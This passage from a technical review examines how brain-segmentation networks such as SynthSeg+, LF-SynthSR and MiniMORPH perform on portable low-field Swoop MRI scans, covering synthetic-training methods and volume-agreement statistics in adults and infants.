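| Putamen | 11.6 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
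| Hippocampus | 8.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Caudate | 8.4 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Amygdala | 3.9 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Pallidum | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

On raw low-field scans, the software could still measure large structures but mostly failed on deep ones. SAMSEG's correlations for the cerebrum, cortex, white matter and ventricles were within 0.03 of those after enhancement. Its correlations for the thalamus, putamen, hippocampus and caudate were not statistically distinguishable from zero, and neither were five of FSL-FIRST's six correlations for deep structures.

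Size doesn't fully explain the results, because SAMSEG did better than LF-SynthSR on the two smallest structures, the amygdala and the pallidum. Contrast may be the reason for the pallidum, which barely stands out on T1-weighted images. In *SynthSR*, a study of ordinary hospital scans, its correlation after conversion to a T1-like image was only 0.47, compared with 0.76 for the hippocampus. SAMSEG could use the T2-weighted scan directly, whereas LF-SynthSR passed only a T1-like image to the segmentation step. The difference could also be chance. With eleven patients, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.41 to 0.95 for SAMSEG's 0.81 and about 0.19 to 0.92 for LF-SynthSR's 0.71.

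The high correlations for large structures are also weaker evidence of accurate segmentation than they seem. People with big heads have more cortex and white matter, so a program that got only head size right would still produce fairly high correlations. Iglesias and colleagues report that SAMSEG segmented the folded cortex poorly, yet its cortical volumes correlated at 0.92. They also found that FSL-FIRST and SAMSEG both gave biased volumes for nearly every structure, and correlation doesn't measure that bias.

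The hippocampus is the most useful case for telling the two failures apart. Its volume correlations were 0.40 and 0.20 on the raw scans, and 0.85 when LF-SynthSR was used on the same patients' scans. If the network had drawn an identical average hippocampus in everyone, the correlation would have been near zero, so the Swoop data must have contained some information about each person's hippocampus. Most of the original error was therefore probably a reading failure. Head size could account for part of the 0.85, because the volumes were not adjusted for it. The comparison also favoured LF-SynthSR, since SynthSeg produced both its labels and the reference labels, while FSL-FIRST and SAMSEG draw the borders by their own rules.

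The journal corrected the article on 1 February 2023 after an incorrect version appeared online. The corrected abstract reports the same eleven patients and the same main correlations.

### What the exclusions hide

Only 11 of the 24 patients (46%) contributed a volume. The correlations measure the software's performance on scans that were already good enough, and a hospital would also want to know how often it gets such a scan. Eight of the 13 exclusions were for coverage or motion, and these were at least partly recording failures that a better segmentation network could not have fixed.

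The scans of the five patients with large strokes, however, may have shown the damage clearly, and the obstacle may have been that the software had learned from brains without such distortion. Future software might read these scans, but the study didn't measure how badly current programs would do on them. Patients with large strokes are among those for whom a bedside scanner is most useful. The study also left out people who could not lie flat or whose build kept them out of the Swoop, and everyone in it was due for a conventional scan. The success rate would probably have been even lower among patients too unstable to leave intensive care.

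### Later versions and later tests

Software that failed in 2022 may not fail now. Iglesias and colleagues cited the 2020 papers on SynthSeg, but a later version, SynthSeg+, adds networks that clean up the labels and flag likely failures. *Robust machine learning segmentation for large-scale analysis of heterogeneous clinical brain MRI* introduced SynthSeg+ and reports its evaluation on more than 15,000 clinical scans.

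*Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry* ran SynthSeg+ on its 23 volunteers' Swoop scans without enhancing the images first. For a single thick-slice axial scan, the median correlation with 3 tesla across 98 structures was 0.88 for T1-weighted and 0.92 for T2-weighted images. Váša, Bennallick and colleagues (2026) revised some of the figures for the combined scans in *Correction to: Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry*, because a coding error had left out one of the three orientations. The single-scan figures did not depend on combining the orientations.

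This is a large improvement on a program that produced nothing usable, but the segmentation software was newer, the Swoop's software already included deep-learning reconstruction, and the participants were healthy volunteers who could lie still. Nobody can tell from these two studies how much each difference contributed.

Volumes measured on low-field scans can be usable and still be far from the correct size. Islam and colleagues ran SynthSeg+ on raw T1-weighted Swoop scans of 50 healthy adults. Compared with the 3-tesla values, mean white-matter volume was 1.6% too small, the hippocampus 15.8% too small and the pallidum 38.2% too small. The lateral ventricles were 54% too large, even though their low-field and high-field volumes correlate very well in other studies. The software must label each border voxel that mixes fluid and tissue as one or the other, and the ventricles have a large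 surface for their volume, so these labels can change their measured size considerably.

Tests of FreeSurfer often don't measure how well it works on the original low-field scans, because many researchers enhance the scans first. *Bridging the gap*, for instance, ran FreeSurfer 7.3.2 on low-field scans of young people only after SynthSR had converted them.

The closest recent test of networks trained only on high-field data was done on infant scans. In *Segmenting infant brains across magnetic fields*, Zalevskyi, Bulut and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 3-tesla scans and on artificial images made from their labels, with simulated low-field artefacts added. They then tested the networks on infant Swoop scans, having used no real Swoop data in training. The better networks outlined the ventricles and caudate well on visual inspection, but their scores were not competitive. For the hippocampus,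 the largest gap between the predicted and reference borders averaged 10 to 12 millimetres with the better training set, as large as the hippocampus is tall.

The choice of training infants mattered more than their number. The smaller training set had 71 scanning sessions of babies aged one to nine months, and the larger had 887 sessions of babies around the time of birth. The Swoop infants were between about one and 16 months old. Networks trained on the smaller set did better on every structure tested. Their border errors for the basal ganglia were about 6 to 7 millimetres, compared with 11 to 12 for networks trained on the larger set. The sets also differed in how the labels were made, but the age gap probably explains the result.

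Further training on Swoop scans reduced the combined error score of the best single hippocampus network from 1.24 to 0.118. The scans had not changed, so much of the earlier error came from how the network interpreted them. Part of the improvement may come from the network learning how the people who made the reference labels drew the borders.

The challenge organisers drew those labels on high-field scans and transferred them to the Swoop images with a simple alignment, which was inaccurate in at least 23 of the 79 training cases. In those cases, the networks' outlines fitted the Swoop images better than the labels did but still scored low.

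## Training on randomised synthetic images

Better training can fix a program that misreads Swoop scans, but few Swoop scans come with hand-drawn labels to train on. Domain randomisation gets around this shortage by training the network on artificial images whose contrast, resolution and noise vary so widely that a real scan looks like one more variation. Engineers used the idea to train robot arms in simulation before brain researchers took it up.

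### How SynthSeg makes its training images

The best-known example in brain imaging is SynthSeg. Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, trained it without a single real image. They started from 1,020 label maps, which are 3D maps that name the structure in every one-millimetre voxel. People had drawn 20 of them by hand, and software had produced the other 1,000 from scans of young adults and of older people, some with Alzheimer's disease. At every training step the generator makes a new image from one of these maps:

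1. It picks a map at random, rotates it by up to 20 degrees, resizes it by up to 20% and bends it smoothly, which gives a brain that belongs to nobody.
2. It draws a random average brightness for each structure, anywhere from 0 to 255, and a random spread of up to 35. Every voxel then gets its own value from that distribution. The spread stands for both the texture of the tissue and the noise of the scanner.
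3. It multiplies the image by a bias field, a smooth pattern of brighter and darker areas like the one an uneven coil produces, and skews the brightness with a random power transform.
4. It chooses a slice direction, blurs the image to imitate thick slices and keeps only slices at a random spacing of up to 9 millimetres.
5. It resamples the result to one-millimetre voxels and pairs it with the deformed label map.

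Leaving out the power transform, the model fits in three lines:

- L = S ∘ φ
- G(x) ~ Normal(μₖ, σₖ²), where k = L(x)
- I = R[K ∗ (G · e^B)]

S is the original label map, φ the random deformation and L the deformed map. G is the first image, in which a voxel x with label k has a brightness sampled from that label's distribution. B is the bias field, K the blur, R the resampling and I the finished training image.

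The network is a U-Net, a common design that shrinks an image in steps to take in its overall layout, then enlarges it again while shortcuts carry the fine detail across. Its task is to recover L from I. Billot and colleagues scored it with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by their combined size. Two regions of 1,000 voxels that share 800 score 0.8. If Y is the network's probability for each label and T the true label (1 or 0), the loss averaged over K labels is:

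Loss = 1 − (1/K) Σₖ [2 Σₓ Yₖ(x)Tₖ(x) / (Σₓ Yₖ(x)² + Σₓ Tₖ(x)²)]

The loss averages over structures, so a hippocampus of about 4,300 voxels counts as much as the white matter on the same side, which has more than 200,000. Training ran for 300,000 steps and took about a week on one graphics card.

### Why it can read a contrast it has never seen

White matter may be the brightest tissue in one of these images and the darkest in the next, so the network cannot learn to identify tissues by brightness. Only the shapes and relative positions of the structures stay the same, and the network has to rely on those. A Swoop scan with an unfamiliar contrast is then no more unusual to the network than the training images, provided that neighbouring tissues differ enough in brightness for a border to show.

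On high-field T1-weighted scans, SynthSeg scored a Dice of 0.88, slightly below the 0.91 scored by networks trained on real scans of that kind. On high-field FLAIR scans with 5-millimetre slices, SynthSeg scored 0.78 and SAMSEG scored 0.64.

Billot and colleagues also retrained the network on more realistic images, matched to the contrast and resolution of each test set. These versions scored 0.026 lower in Dice on average. The group argues that any simulation makes wrong assumptions, and that random variation keeps the network from depending on them. Training on a wider variety of brains also helped. Among the 30 older people with the largest ventricles for their head size, adding the 1,000 automatic maps to the 20 manual ones raised the Dice score by 0.047.

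### What the generator leaves out

Random contrast covers a lot, but SynthSeg's training images lack several features of a Swoop scan, including some of its noise. SynthSeg adds noise before it blurs the image, whereas a scanner adds it to the thick slice itself. By the paper's formula, the blur for a 5-millimetre slice cuts random noise about 3.6-fold, so thick-slice training images tend to be smooth, unlike Swoop images, which are noisy as well as thick-sliced.

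Blurring also can't produce the dark gaps between tissue and fluid in the Swoop's older T1-weighted scans, because it always gives a mixed voxel a brightness between those of its tissues. This may be one reason SynthSeg does better on the Swoop's T2-weighted scans.

Geometric distortion is a subtler omission. The generator bends the labels and the image together, so the network learns to follow whatever shape it receives, including a distorted one. *On the accuracy of image registration in portable low-field 3D brain MRI* reports that programs that align one scan with another worked well on high-field scans downsampled to imitate portable ones, but less well on real low-field scans, mainly because of distortion and other artefacts. Similarly, Laguna, Schleicher and colleagues (2022) found in *Super-resolution of portable low-field MRI in real scenarios* that enhancement models trained on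 downsampled high-field scans did not carry over to real portable ones.

SynthSeg draws the noise in each voxel independently, so it never produces the stripes and ghosts that interference and motion cause. Developers can add simulated artefacts, as Zalevskyi and colleagues did with motion, ghosting and spikes for their infant networks, but they warn that the networks remain vulnerable to artefacts missing from the training images. *Subject-Specific Low-Field MRI Synthesis via a Neural Operator* (2026) instead trains a network on a small number of paired scans to turn high-field images into low-field ones, on the grounds that added noise and smoothing fail to reproduce the loss of contrast. This requires paired scans, which randomisation was meant to avoid.

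The last gap is the limited range of disease in the synthetic images. SynthSeg's generator adds white-matter lesions to half of its maps, and removing that step lowered the scores, mostly on scans of older people. The generator adds no strokes, bleeds or tumours, and Billot and colleagues left the effect of such damage to future work.

### WMH-SynthSeg

White-matter hyperintensities (WMH) are patches that look bright on FLAIR scans. They are common in people with high blood pressure, are associated with stroke and cognitive decline, and are a hallmark of multiple sclerosis. Laso, Cerri and colleagues (2023) built WMH-SynthSeg, described in *Quantifying white matter hyperintensity and brain volumes*, to label WMH and 36 brain regions on scans of any contrast.

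Fully random brightness works badly for lesions, which have no fixed shape or position and are identified mainly by their brightness relative to the surrounding white matter. The group therefore restricted the randomisation so that the generator makes lesions darker when the white matter is bright, as on a T1-weighted scan, and brighter when it is dark, as on a T2-weighted or FLAIR scan. On high-field FLAIR scans, this rule raised the Dice score for lesions from 0.54 to 0.62.

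Other changes were aimed at portable scanners. The generator doubles the strength of the noise and the bias field. A quarter of its images have the Swoop's standard resolution, another quarter have cruder but more even voxels of 2 to 5 millimetres, and the rest imitate research scans and ordinary clinical ones. The network also has to predict the bias field and a clean T1-weighted image, which makes it more robust:

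Loss = CE − Dice + |I − Î| + |log B − log B̂|

Here I is the real T1-weighted scan after the same deformation as the labels, B is the bias field, and hats mark the network's predictions. CE is cross-entropy, which penalises every wrongly labelled voxel. The group needed it because the Dice score for lesions is zero in a healthy brain whatever the network outputs, so Dice alone can't discourage false lesions.

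WMH-SynthSeg still marks some lesions that aren't there. On high-field scans of 20 healthy children and adolescents, who should have had none, it labelled an average of 950 cubic millimetres as lesion. Without the brightness rule and the two additions to the loss, the figure was 1,850. An error of that size could mislead a doctor looking for the first few lesions in a young adult, but it matters less in people with extensive disease. *Automated Segmentation of White Matter Hyperintensities on Portable Low-Field Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, by Johnson, Smith and colleagues, covers 161 such patients, whose lesions averaged about 9,000 cubic millimetres or more on the Swoop.

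### Why SynthSeg failed in 2022 and worked later

SynthSeg gave no usable result on the raw Swoop scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, but the program had changed by 2025, when two studies reported usable volumes from raw scans. *Accurate super-resolution low-field brain MRI* (Iglesias, Schleicher and colleagues, 2022), the hospital study, appeared as a preprint in February 2022. *Robust Segmentation of Brain MRI in the Wild with Hierarchical CNNs* (2022) followed a month later and described the design behind SynthSeg+. That design has two segmentation networks, trained separately on randomised images, with a clean-up step between them.

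The scans had also changed by the time of *Morphological Brain Analysis Using Ultra Low-Field MRI* (Hsu, Marchetto and colleagues, 2025), which used scanner software versions 8.2.0 to 8.6.1, all with deep-learning reconstruction. The team scanned healthy volunteers in axial, coronal and sagittal slices and combined the scans into one image made of 1.5-millimetre cubes before segmenting it. The table compares the studies, using Dice to measure overlap with labels from the same person's high-field scan.

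| Study | Program | Raw Swoop input | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iglesias and colleagues | Original SynthSeg, probably | Thick-slice T1 and T2, 2020–21 | No usable result |
| *UniField++* | SynthSeg version 1 | T1, T2 and FLAIR | 0.57 (mean, 31 labels) |
| *Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry* | SynthSeg+ | One axial T2 | 0.62 (median, 98 labels) |
| Hsu and colleagues | SynthSeg+ | Three T2 scans combined | 0.74–0.82 (four large regions) |

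*UniField++* (2026) suggests that the old version of SynthSeg still struggles on Swoop scans, since its score rose to 0.80 after an enhancement model processed them. *PhyMRI-SR* (2026) also reports that SynthSeg fails to produce complete and reliable segmentations at 64 millitesla, but does not specify the version. Both papers present enhancement methods, so poor results on raw scans help their case.

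The version can't be the whole explanation, because 0.57 and 0.62 are close. The gap is probably wider than it looks, since many of the 98 labels are small patches of cortex, where a slight shift greatly reduces overlap. But "usable" also means something different in the later studies, which rely mainly on correlations between volumes. These can be high even when the outlines overlap only moderately.

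Contrast made a clear difference. Hsu and colleagues found that the correlation with high field for the hippocampus was 0.83 on combined T2-weighted scans and 0.65 on T1-weighted ones. Voxel shape mattered less on raw scans. *Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry* reported a Dice of 0.65 for a T2-weighted scan with 2.2-millimetre cubic voxels, only slightly better than the thick-slice axial scan. In *Portable, low-field magnetic resonance imaging for evaluation of Alzheimer's disease*, Sorby-Adams, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a significant benefit from cubic voxels of 3 millimetres or less, but they enhanced every scan before running SynthSeg. Combining scans gave the best results but wasn't essential. Hsu and colleagues found that coronal and sagittal T2-weighted scans together did about as well as all three for grey matter, white matter and the hippocampus, which saves about six minutes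 of scanning.

None of these studies ran both the original and new versions of the program on the same Swoop scans. *Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry*, by a King's College London group, published its raw images, and running the original version on them would show how much the new version contributed.

### Fine-tuning, templates and the infant challenges

Randomised training can't fix a mismatch in anatomy. SynthSeg was trained on adult brains, and a baby's brain differs in proportions as well as contrast. Most work on alternatives has therefore been on infants, much of it through LISA, a yearly challenge in which teams segment Swoop scans of healthy babies from South Africa, Uganda and Pakistan.

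One approach is to fine-tune an existing network, which means continuing to train it on a small set of labelled Swoop scans. Zalevskyi and colleagues fine-tuned on up to 79 infants and combined several networks, reaching a Dice of 0.71 for the hippocampus and 0.87 for the basal ganglia in 12 further infants. Fine-tuned networks also learn the errors in their labels. Networks fine-tuned only on the 23 misaligned label sets had combined error scores of 0.43 to 0.49, against 0.118 for the best single hippocampus network, which was trained only on well-aligned labels. The group also got better networks from labels drawn directly on the blurry Swoop images than from labels transferred from high-field scans, even though the challenge scored networks against the transferred labels.

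*PhyMRI-SR* uses a similar method. Software labels the high-field scan in each pair, and a new U-Net learns to reproduce those labels from the matching Swoop slices. The U-Net distinguishes only grey matter, white matter and fluid.

MiniMORPH uses templates instead of a trained network. Ringshaw, Bourke and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Validity of Ultra-Low-Field MRI*, applied it to South African infants. Their four templates were average brains built from the study's own children at about 3, 6, 12 and 18 months. The software warps the template for the child's age onto a T2-weighted image combined from three scans. It carries over maps of where tissue and fluid usually lie, and sorts the voxels into tissue, fluid and skull. It then cuts out each structure with a mask from an atlas. Grey and white matter count as a single class, so the caudate's border with white matter comes entirely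 from the warped mask, and only its border with fluid depends directly on the brightness of the scan.

This makes the method robust to poor contrast but dependent on good alignment, which distortion and motion make harder. Of 535 Swoop scans in the study, 97 failed the quality check, 77 of them because of motion, and the babies whose scans failed were younger on average. The template also changes abruptly with age. A baby scanned just before five months gets the 3-month template and one scanned just after gets the 6-month template, so part of an apparent growth spurt could come from the switch.

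| Approach | Data needed | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| SynthSeg+ without retraining | None from the user | Infants, large lesions, artefacts absent from training |
| Fine-tuning | Tens of labelled Swoop scans, often with paired high-field scans | Misaligned labels; possibly new software or patients |
| MiniMORPH | A template for each age and three T2-weighted scans | Motion, poor alignment, unusual anatomy |

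### When the scan shows too little to draw a border

SynthSeg returns a complete brain segmentation for every scan, with no label for uncertain areas. It also draws its outlines on a one-millimetre grid whatever the resolution of the input. Its developers acknowledge in *Synthetic data in generalizable, learning-based neuroimaging* that they expect crisper and more accurate results from sharper scans, but the grid size doesn't indicate the quality of the result.

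The program learns to fill gaps during training. The generator draws the brightness of each structure at random, so in roughly one training image in 13 the averages of two given neighbours lie within 10 units of each other on the 255-unit scale, and the border between them almost disappears. The loss still penalises errors in that border, so the network scores best by placing it where it usually lies, given the structures that are visible. It will do the same on a scan where noise hides the edge of the hippocampus, and the outline will look as definite as any other.

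On some difficult scans, the model's output still reflects the patient's own anatomy. Billot and colleagues compared hippocampal volume in 50 people with Alzheimer's disease and 50 without, using high-field FLAIR scans with 5-millimetre slices, on which the hippocampus appears in only two or three slices. The groups differed by 1.24 standard deviations when measured with their model, compared with 1.38 with FreeSurfer on sharp T1-weighted scans and 0.53 with SAMSEG on the same FLAIR scans.

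This result is weaker evidence for a single patient. Large ventricles and a small hippocampus often occur together in Alzheimer's disease, and SynthSeg's label maps included such brains. A network could therefore draw a smaller hippocampus partly because it detects large ventricles. That would be right on average but wrong for a patient whose hippocampus has shrunk while the ventricles remain normal. Those FLAIR scans were also much sharper within each slice than Swoop scans.

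*Automated quality assessment using appearance-based simulations and hippocampus segmentation* (2024), an early LISA entry, got its best results for the infant hippocampus by aligning the average mask of the study's babies to each new scan. This beat both deep learning and ready-made tools built mainly for adults. But in one baby the average mask missed the hand-drawn hippocampus altogether, and the group judged that the method's outlines needed vast improvement before anyone used them for detailed analysis.

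*UltimateSynth* compared its own network with SynthSeg on 2,030 T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR images, and its own network's volumes varied less between images of the same person in 15 of 16 structures. A network that segments the anatomy more accurately would give this result, but so would one that relies more heavily on an average brain, because the average stays the same from scan to scan.

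## Agreement between brain volumes measured on portable and conventional scanners

A doctor who gets a hippocampal volume from a Swoop scan needs to know how much it may differ from the volume a 3-tesla scan of the same patient would give. Many papers report a correlation instead, which can be perfect even when every volume is wrong. Suppose three people have hippocampi of 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 millilitres, and a portable scanner reads all of them 10% low, as 2.7, 3.15 and 3.6. The correlation is exactly 1 because the readings are proportional to the true volumes. But a clinic that treats anything below 3.2 millilitres as shrunken would wrongly flag the second person, whose true volume is 3.5 millilitres.

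### What each statistic measures

The studies rely mainly on five statistics, which give quite different verdicts on this example.

- The Pearson correlation, r, is 1 for any rising straight line, so it ignores a constant or proportional error.
- Lin's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) measures how closely the pairs follow the one line on which both scanners give the same volume. If x and y are the two sets of volumes, with means μ and standard deviations σ, then CCC = 2rσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²). It can never exceed r. In the example it is 0.71.
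- A Bland–Altman analysis works on the differences between the two scanners. Their mean is the bias, here −0.35 millilitres. The limits of agreement, which are the bias plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, should contain about 95% of them. Here they run from −0.45 to −0.25 millilitres.
- The Dice coefficient depends on where the outlines lie, so two outlines of equal volume can lie side by side and score zero. In the example Dice can reach 0.95 at best, if each low reading lies wholly inside the true hippocampus.
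- Test–retest repeatability measures how much the result changes when the same person has a second scan. A scanner that reads 10% low every time is perfectly repeatable.

Hsu and colleagues express repeatability as a coefficient of variation, the typical scatter of repeated measurements as a percentage of their size. For N people with first and second volumes a and b, it is (√π/N) Σ |a − b| / (a + b). Other groups use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of all variation that comes from lasting differences between people. ICC(3,1), a version common in this field, ignores a constant offset between two sessions, so it could be close to 1 even if two scanners always differ by 5% of the average volume.

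The clinic could correct for a steady bias by lowering its cutoff by 10%, to 2.88 millilitres, which would classify all three people correctly. Adjusting the cutoff would not remove errors that vary unpredictably from one person to the next.

Correlation and CCC also depend on how much brain volumes vary among participants. Random errors of about 0.2 millilitres barely lower r in a group whose hippocampi range from 2 to 5 millilitres, but they lower it greatly in a group that ranges from 3.4 to 3.6. A high r from a varied group therefore doesn't mean that the scanner can correctly rank people with similar volumes.

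### Healthy adults

In *Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry*, a King's College London group scanned 23 volunteers, aged 20 to 69, on a 3-tesla machine and then immediately on a Swoop. Within 36 days, the volunteers had another session on an identical Swoop at a different site. The table gives the median across the 98 structures that SynthSeg+ measured.

| Swoop scan | r with 3 T | CCC with 3 T | Dice with 3 T | ICC between the two Swoops |
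|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, one axial scan | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| T1, three scans combined | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| T2, one axial scan | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| T2, 2.2 mm cubes | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.65 | – |
| T2, three scans combined | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Volumes from the combined T1-weighted and T2-weighted scans correlate equally well (r) with the 3-tesla volumes, but agreement (CCC) is much lower for the T1-weighted scans because their volumes depart from the line of equality. The group suspects the older T1 settings are the cause, since they leave cerebrospinal fluid partly bright.

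The figures for combined scans need some caution because they come from the original article, before the 2026 correction. The original also gives two values for the best median CCC, 0.89 in its table and 0.92 in its text.

Volumes from the combined T2-weighted Swoop scans were smaller than those at 3 tesla by 1.5% for the cortex, 3.7% for deep grey matter and 4.4% for white matter, but 24.6% larger for cerebrospinal fluid. Across the 98 structures, bias ranged from −25.7% to +28.0%, and half of them had a bias between −4.5% and −0.9%. The right amygdala had the lowest correlation, 0.71.

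Segmentations from the two Swoop scanners also overlapped more with each other than with those from the 3-tesla scanner (median Dice of 0.81 against 0.74). Both Swoops blur the brain in the same way, so they share some of the same errors.

Hsu and colleagues compared combined Swoop scans of 33 healthy adults with high-field scans of the same people, taken up to a year earlier on 1.5-, 3- and 7-tesla machines. Twenty volunteers also had a repeat Swoop session. For comparison, the group calculated the variation between repeated 3-tesla scans of 45 other people from the Human Connectome Project, a public research collection. The table covers the T2-weighted scans.

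| Structure | r | CCC | Mean difference from high field | Rescan variation, Swoop | Rescan variation, 3 T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter | 0.95 | 0.89 | about −3% | 0.79% | 0.41% |
| White matter | 0.95 | 0.96 | – | 0.60% | 0.34% |
| Hippocampus | 0.83 | 0.63 | about −6% | 3.04% | 0.74% |
| Lateral ventricles | 0.98 | 0.93 | about +16% | 2.97% | 2.76% |

The printed white-matter figures can't both be right, because CCC never exceeds r. The T1-weighted results contain a larger conflict of the same kind, with a CCC of 0.94 and an r of 0.91. The error is probably small, but the exact white-matter values are unreliable.

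The hippocampus had the weakest volume agreement even though its Dice score was higher than that of grey matter (0.82 versus 0.74). The cortex is a thin folded sheet, so a slight shift greatly reduces its overlap but barely changes its total volume. The hippocampus is compact, so its outline overlaps well. However, its volume varies less between healthy people, and a modest error makes it harder to rank them by volume.

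Part of the disagreement comes from voxel size. When Hsu and colleagues downsampled the high-field images to the 1.5-millimetre cubic voxels of the combined Swoop scans, the hippocampal CCC rose from 0.63 to 0.72 and the grey-matter CCC from 0.89 to 0.94. The remaining disagreement could come from contrast, noise, distortion or the time between scans.

Between repeat scans, hippocampal volumes varied about four times as much on the Swoop as on the 3-tesla scanner, while ventricular volumes varied about equally on both. T1-weighted scans were less repeatable than T2-weighted scans, with a hippocampal variation of 4.44% and a CCC between the two sessions of 0.68, compared with 0.97 for T2-weighted scans.

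### Volumes from enhanced images

Enhancement software can bring the average volume much closer to the 3-tesla one, but how much closer depends on the software. Islam and colleagues also ran SynthSeg+ on two enhanced versions of their 50 volunteers' Swoop scans. They made one with SynthSR, a publicly available network they used unmodified, and the other with LoHiResGAN (spelled HiLoResGAN in the paper's abstract), which they had trained on scans from 42 other people.

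| Structure, both sides | 3 T mean (mL) | Raw 64 mT | SynthSR | LoHiResGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space inside the skull | 1,531 | −0.7% | +1.7% | +0.9% |
| Cerebral cortex | 562 | −7.1% | −2.1% | −1.1% |
| Lateral ventricles | 16.9 | +54.0% | +55.0% | −0.2% |
| Thalamus | 15.3 | −11.4% | −8.7% | −0.4% |
| Putamen | 11.6 | −20.4% | +1.5% | −1.3% |
| Hippocampus | 8.6 | −15.8% | +7.0% | −1.5% |
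| Amygdala | 3.9 | −22.4% | −4.3% | −1.3% |
| Pallidum | 3.5 | −38.2% | +7.6% | 0.0% |

SynthSR improved agreement for most deep structures, but it left the overestimate of ventricular volume unchanged and turned an underestimate of hippocampal volume into an overestimate. LoHiResGAN came within 1.5% of the 3-tesla volume in nearly every row, but it had an advantage because its training pairs came from the same cohort and two scanners as the test data. A hospital with another 3-tesla machine, newer Swoop software or sick patients can't count on the same result.

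Similar mean volumes are also weak evidence that the measurements agree for each person. Hippocampal volumes from LoHiResGAN varied between people as much as the 3-tesla ones (a standard deviation of 0.80 millilitres in both), so the model wasn't generating an average hippocampus for everyone. But individual volumes can still be wrong even when the mean and spread are right.

The paper's regression analysis should show how well the volumes agree, but its coefficients and the mean volumes can't both be correct. For the hippocampus on raw scans, the published regression line predicts about 15.1 millilitres from the 3-tesla mean of 8.6, but the measured mean was 7.24. For now, the case for LoHiResGAN depends on the averages.

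Sorby-Adams and colleagues tested volume measurements in patients who would need them, mainly 54 memory clinic outpatients (30 with mild cognitive impairment and 24 with Alzheimer's disease). They enhanced the Swoop scans with LF-SynthSR and then segmented them with SynthSeg.

LF-SynthSR originally needed two input scans, and errors in aligning them could damage the output. A new version accepts a single scan of any contrast. In 20 healthy volunteers, the correlation between hippocampal volumes from portable and 3-tesla scans rose from 0.70 to 0.89 when the new version used only the T1-weighted scan. The typical absolute difference between these volumes fell from 7.1% to 3.3%, and to 2.3% with only the T2-weighted scan. Islam and colleagues gave SynthSR two aligned scans, so alignment errors may have contributed to their weaker SynthSR results.

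Outlines from scans with cubic voxels of 3 millimetres or less overlapped better with the 3-tesla outlines than those from thick-slice scans did. In ten volunteers, outlines from repeat scans also overlapped better with 3-millimetre cubic voxels than with thick slices. Hippocampal volume changed less, typically differing by under 5% at every resolution, including thick slices. Small cubic voxels therefore help the software place the border more than they help it measure the total volume.

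In the memory-clinic patients, hippocampal volumes from the Swoop correlated at 0.85 with those from conventional hospital scans. The median difference was 2.8%, and a quarter of the patients differed by more than 7.3%. Some of the difference may be real change in the brain, since the two scans were on average seven months apart. Sorby-Adams and colleagues cite earlier work that puts hippocampal loss at 3 to 5% a year in people who go on to develop Alzheimer's disease. Over seven months, that would be 1.8 to 2.9%, about as large as the median difference.

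Agreement was higher for the lateral ventricles (r = 0.99) and the whole brain (r = 0.97) than for white-matter hyperintensities. Hyperintensity volumes on Swoop and conventional FLAIR scans, both measured with WMH-SynthSeg, correlated at r = 0.82 in the memory-clinic patients and r = 0.92 in 23 people with vascular risk factors.

### South African infants

The Khula South Africa study is the largest paired comparison here and best shows how the mix of participants affects a correlation. Ringshaw and colleagues used MiniMORPH to measure brain volumes on Swoop and 3-tesla scans from 78 infants aged roughly 2 to 22 months, with each infant's two scans taken at most 90 days apart.

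Across all ages, the correlation and CCC were 0.96 and 0.95 for the volume inside the skull, 0.97 and 0.96 for the putamen, 0.89 and 0.86 for the caudate, and 0.87 and 0.79 for the corpus callosum. The group called the correspondence excellent. But infants' heads grow so quickly that almost any method can distinguish a 3-month-old from an 18-month-old, which raises the pooled correlation. The results are less consistent within single age groups.

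| Age group | Pairs | r, skull volume | Bias, skull volume | r, corpus callosum | CCC, corpus callosum | Bias, corpus callosum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25 | 0.64 | −1.8% | 0.69 | 0.60 | −5.6% |
| 6 months | 18 | 0.94 | +0.8% | 0.90 | 0.79 | +6.8% |
| 12 months | 28 | 0.88 | +5.0% | 0.82 | 0.51 | +12.2% |
| 18 months | 7 | 0.93 | +3.5% | 0.92 | 0.63 | +14.7% |

At 3 months the correlation for skull volume is only 0.64. The brain shows little contrast on MRI at that age, and the earliest scans in the study used older scanner software. At 12 months the infants were about two weeks older on average at the 3-tesla scan than at the Swoop scan. That gap can't explain why the Swoop volumes were larger, because growth would have made the 3-tesla volumes larger.

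The error for the corpus callosum is the most awkward because its bias changes sign with age. If its volume is measured as 5.6% too small at 3 months and 14.7% too large at 18 months, it will appear to have grown about 21% more than it has. Ringshaw and colleagues chose the corpus callosum, caudate and putamen because earlier 3-tesla studies had linked anaemia in pregnancy to smaller volumes in the child, by 7 to 8% for the corpus callosum, 5 to 6% for the caudate and 4% for the putamen. A comparison of infants of the same age might still detect an effect of that size, because the bias would affect both groups. If one group were a few months older, bias alone could produce a difference as large as the expected effect.

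Putamen volumes were the most dependable. The line relating Swoop volumes to 3-tesla volumes did not differ significantly from perfect agreement. The group thinks the putamen's iron content helps, since iron makes it stand out as dark on T2-weighted images.

### How good is the reference?

Every study here treats the high-field volume as correct, although software measured that volume too. In the four adult studies, the main reference came from a version of SynthSeg, the same family of programs used to measure the Swoop scans. Ringshaw and colleagues used MiniMORPH with the same age templates on scans from both scanners. If a program always draws the tail of the hippocampus too short, the error will affect both measurements and cancel out of the comparison. The same happens when a template or a learned prior pulls both outlines towards a typical brain.

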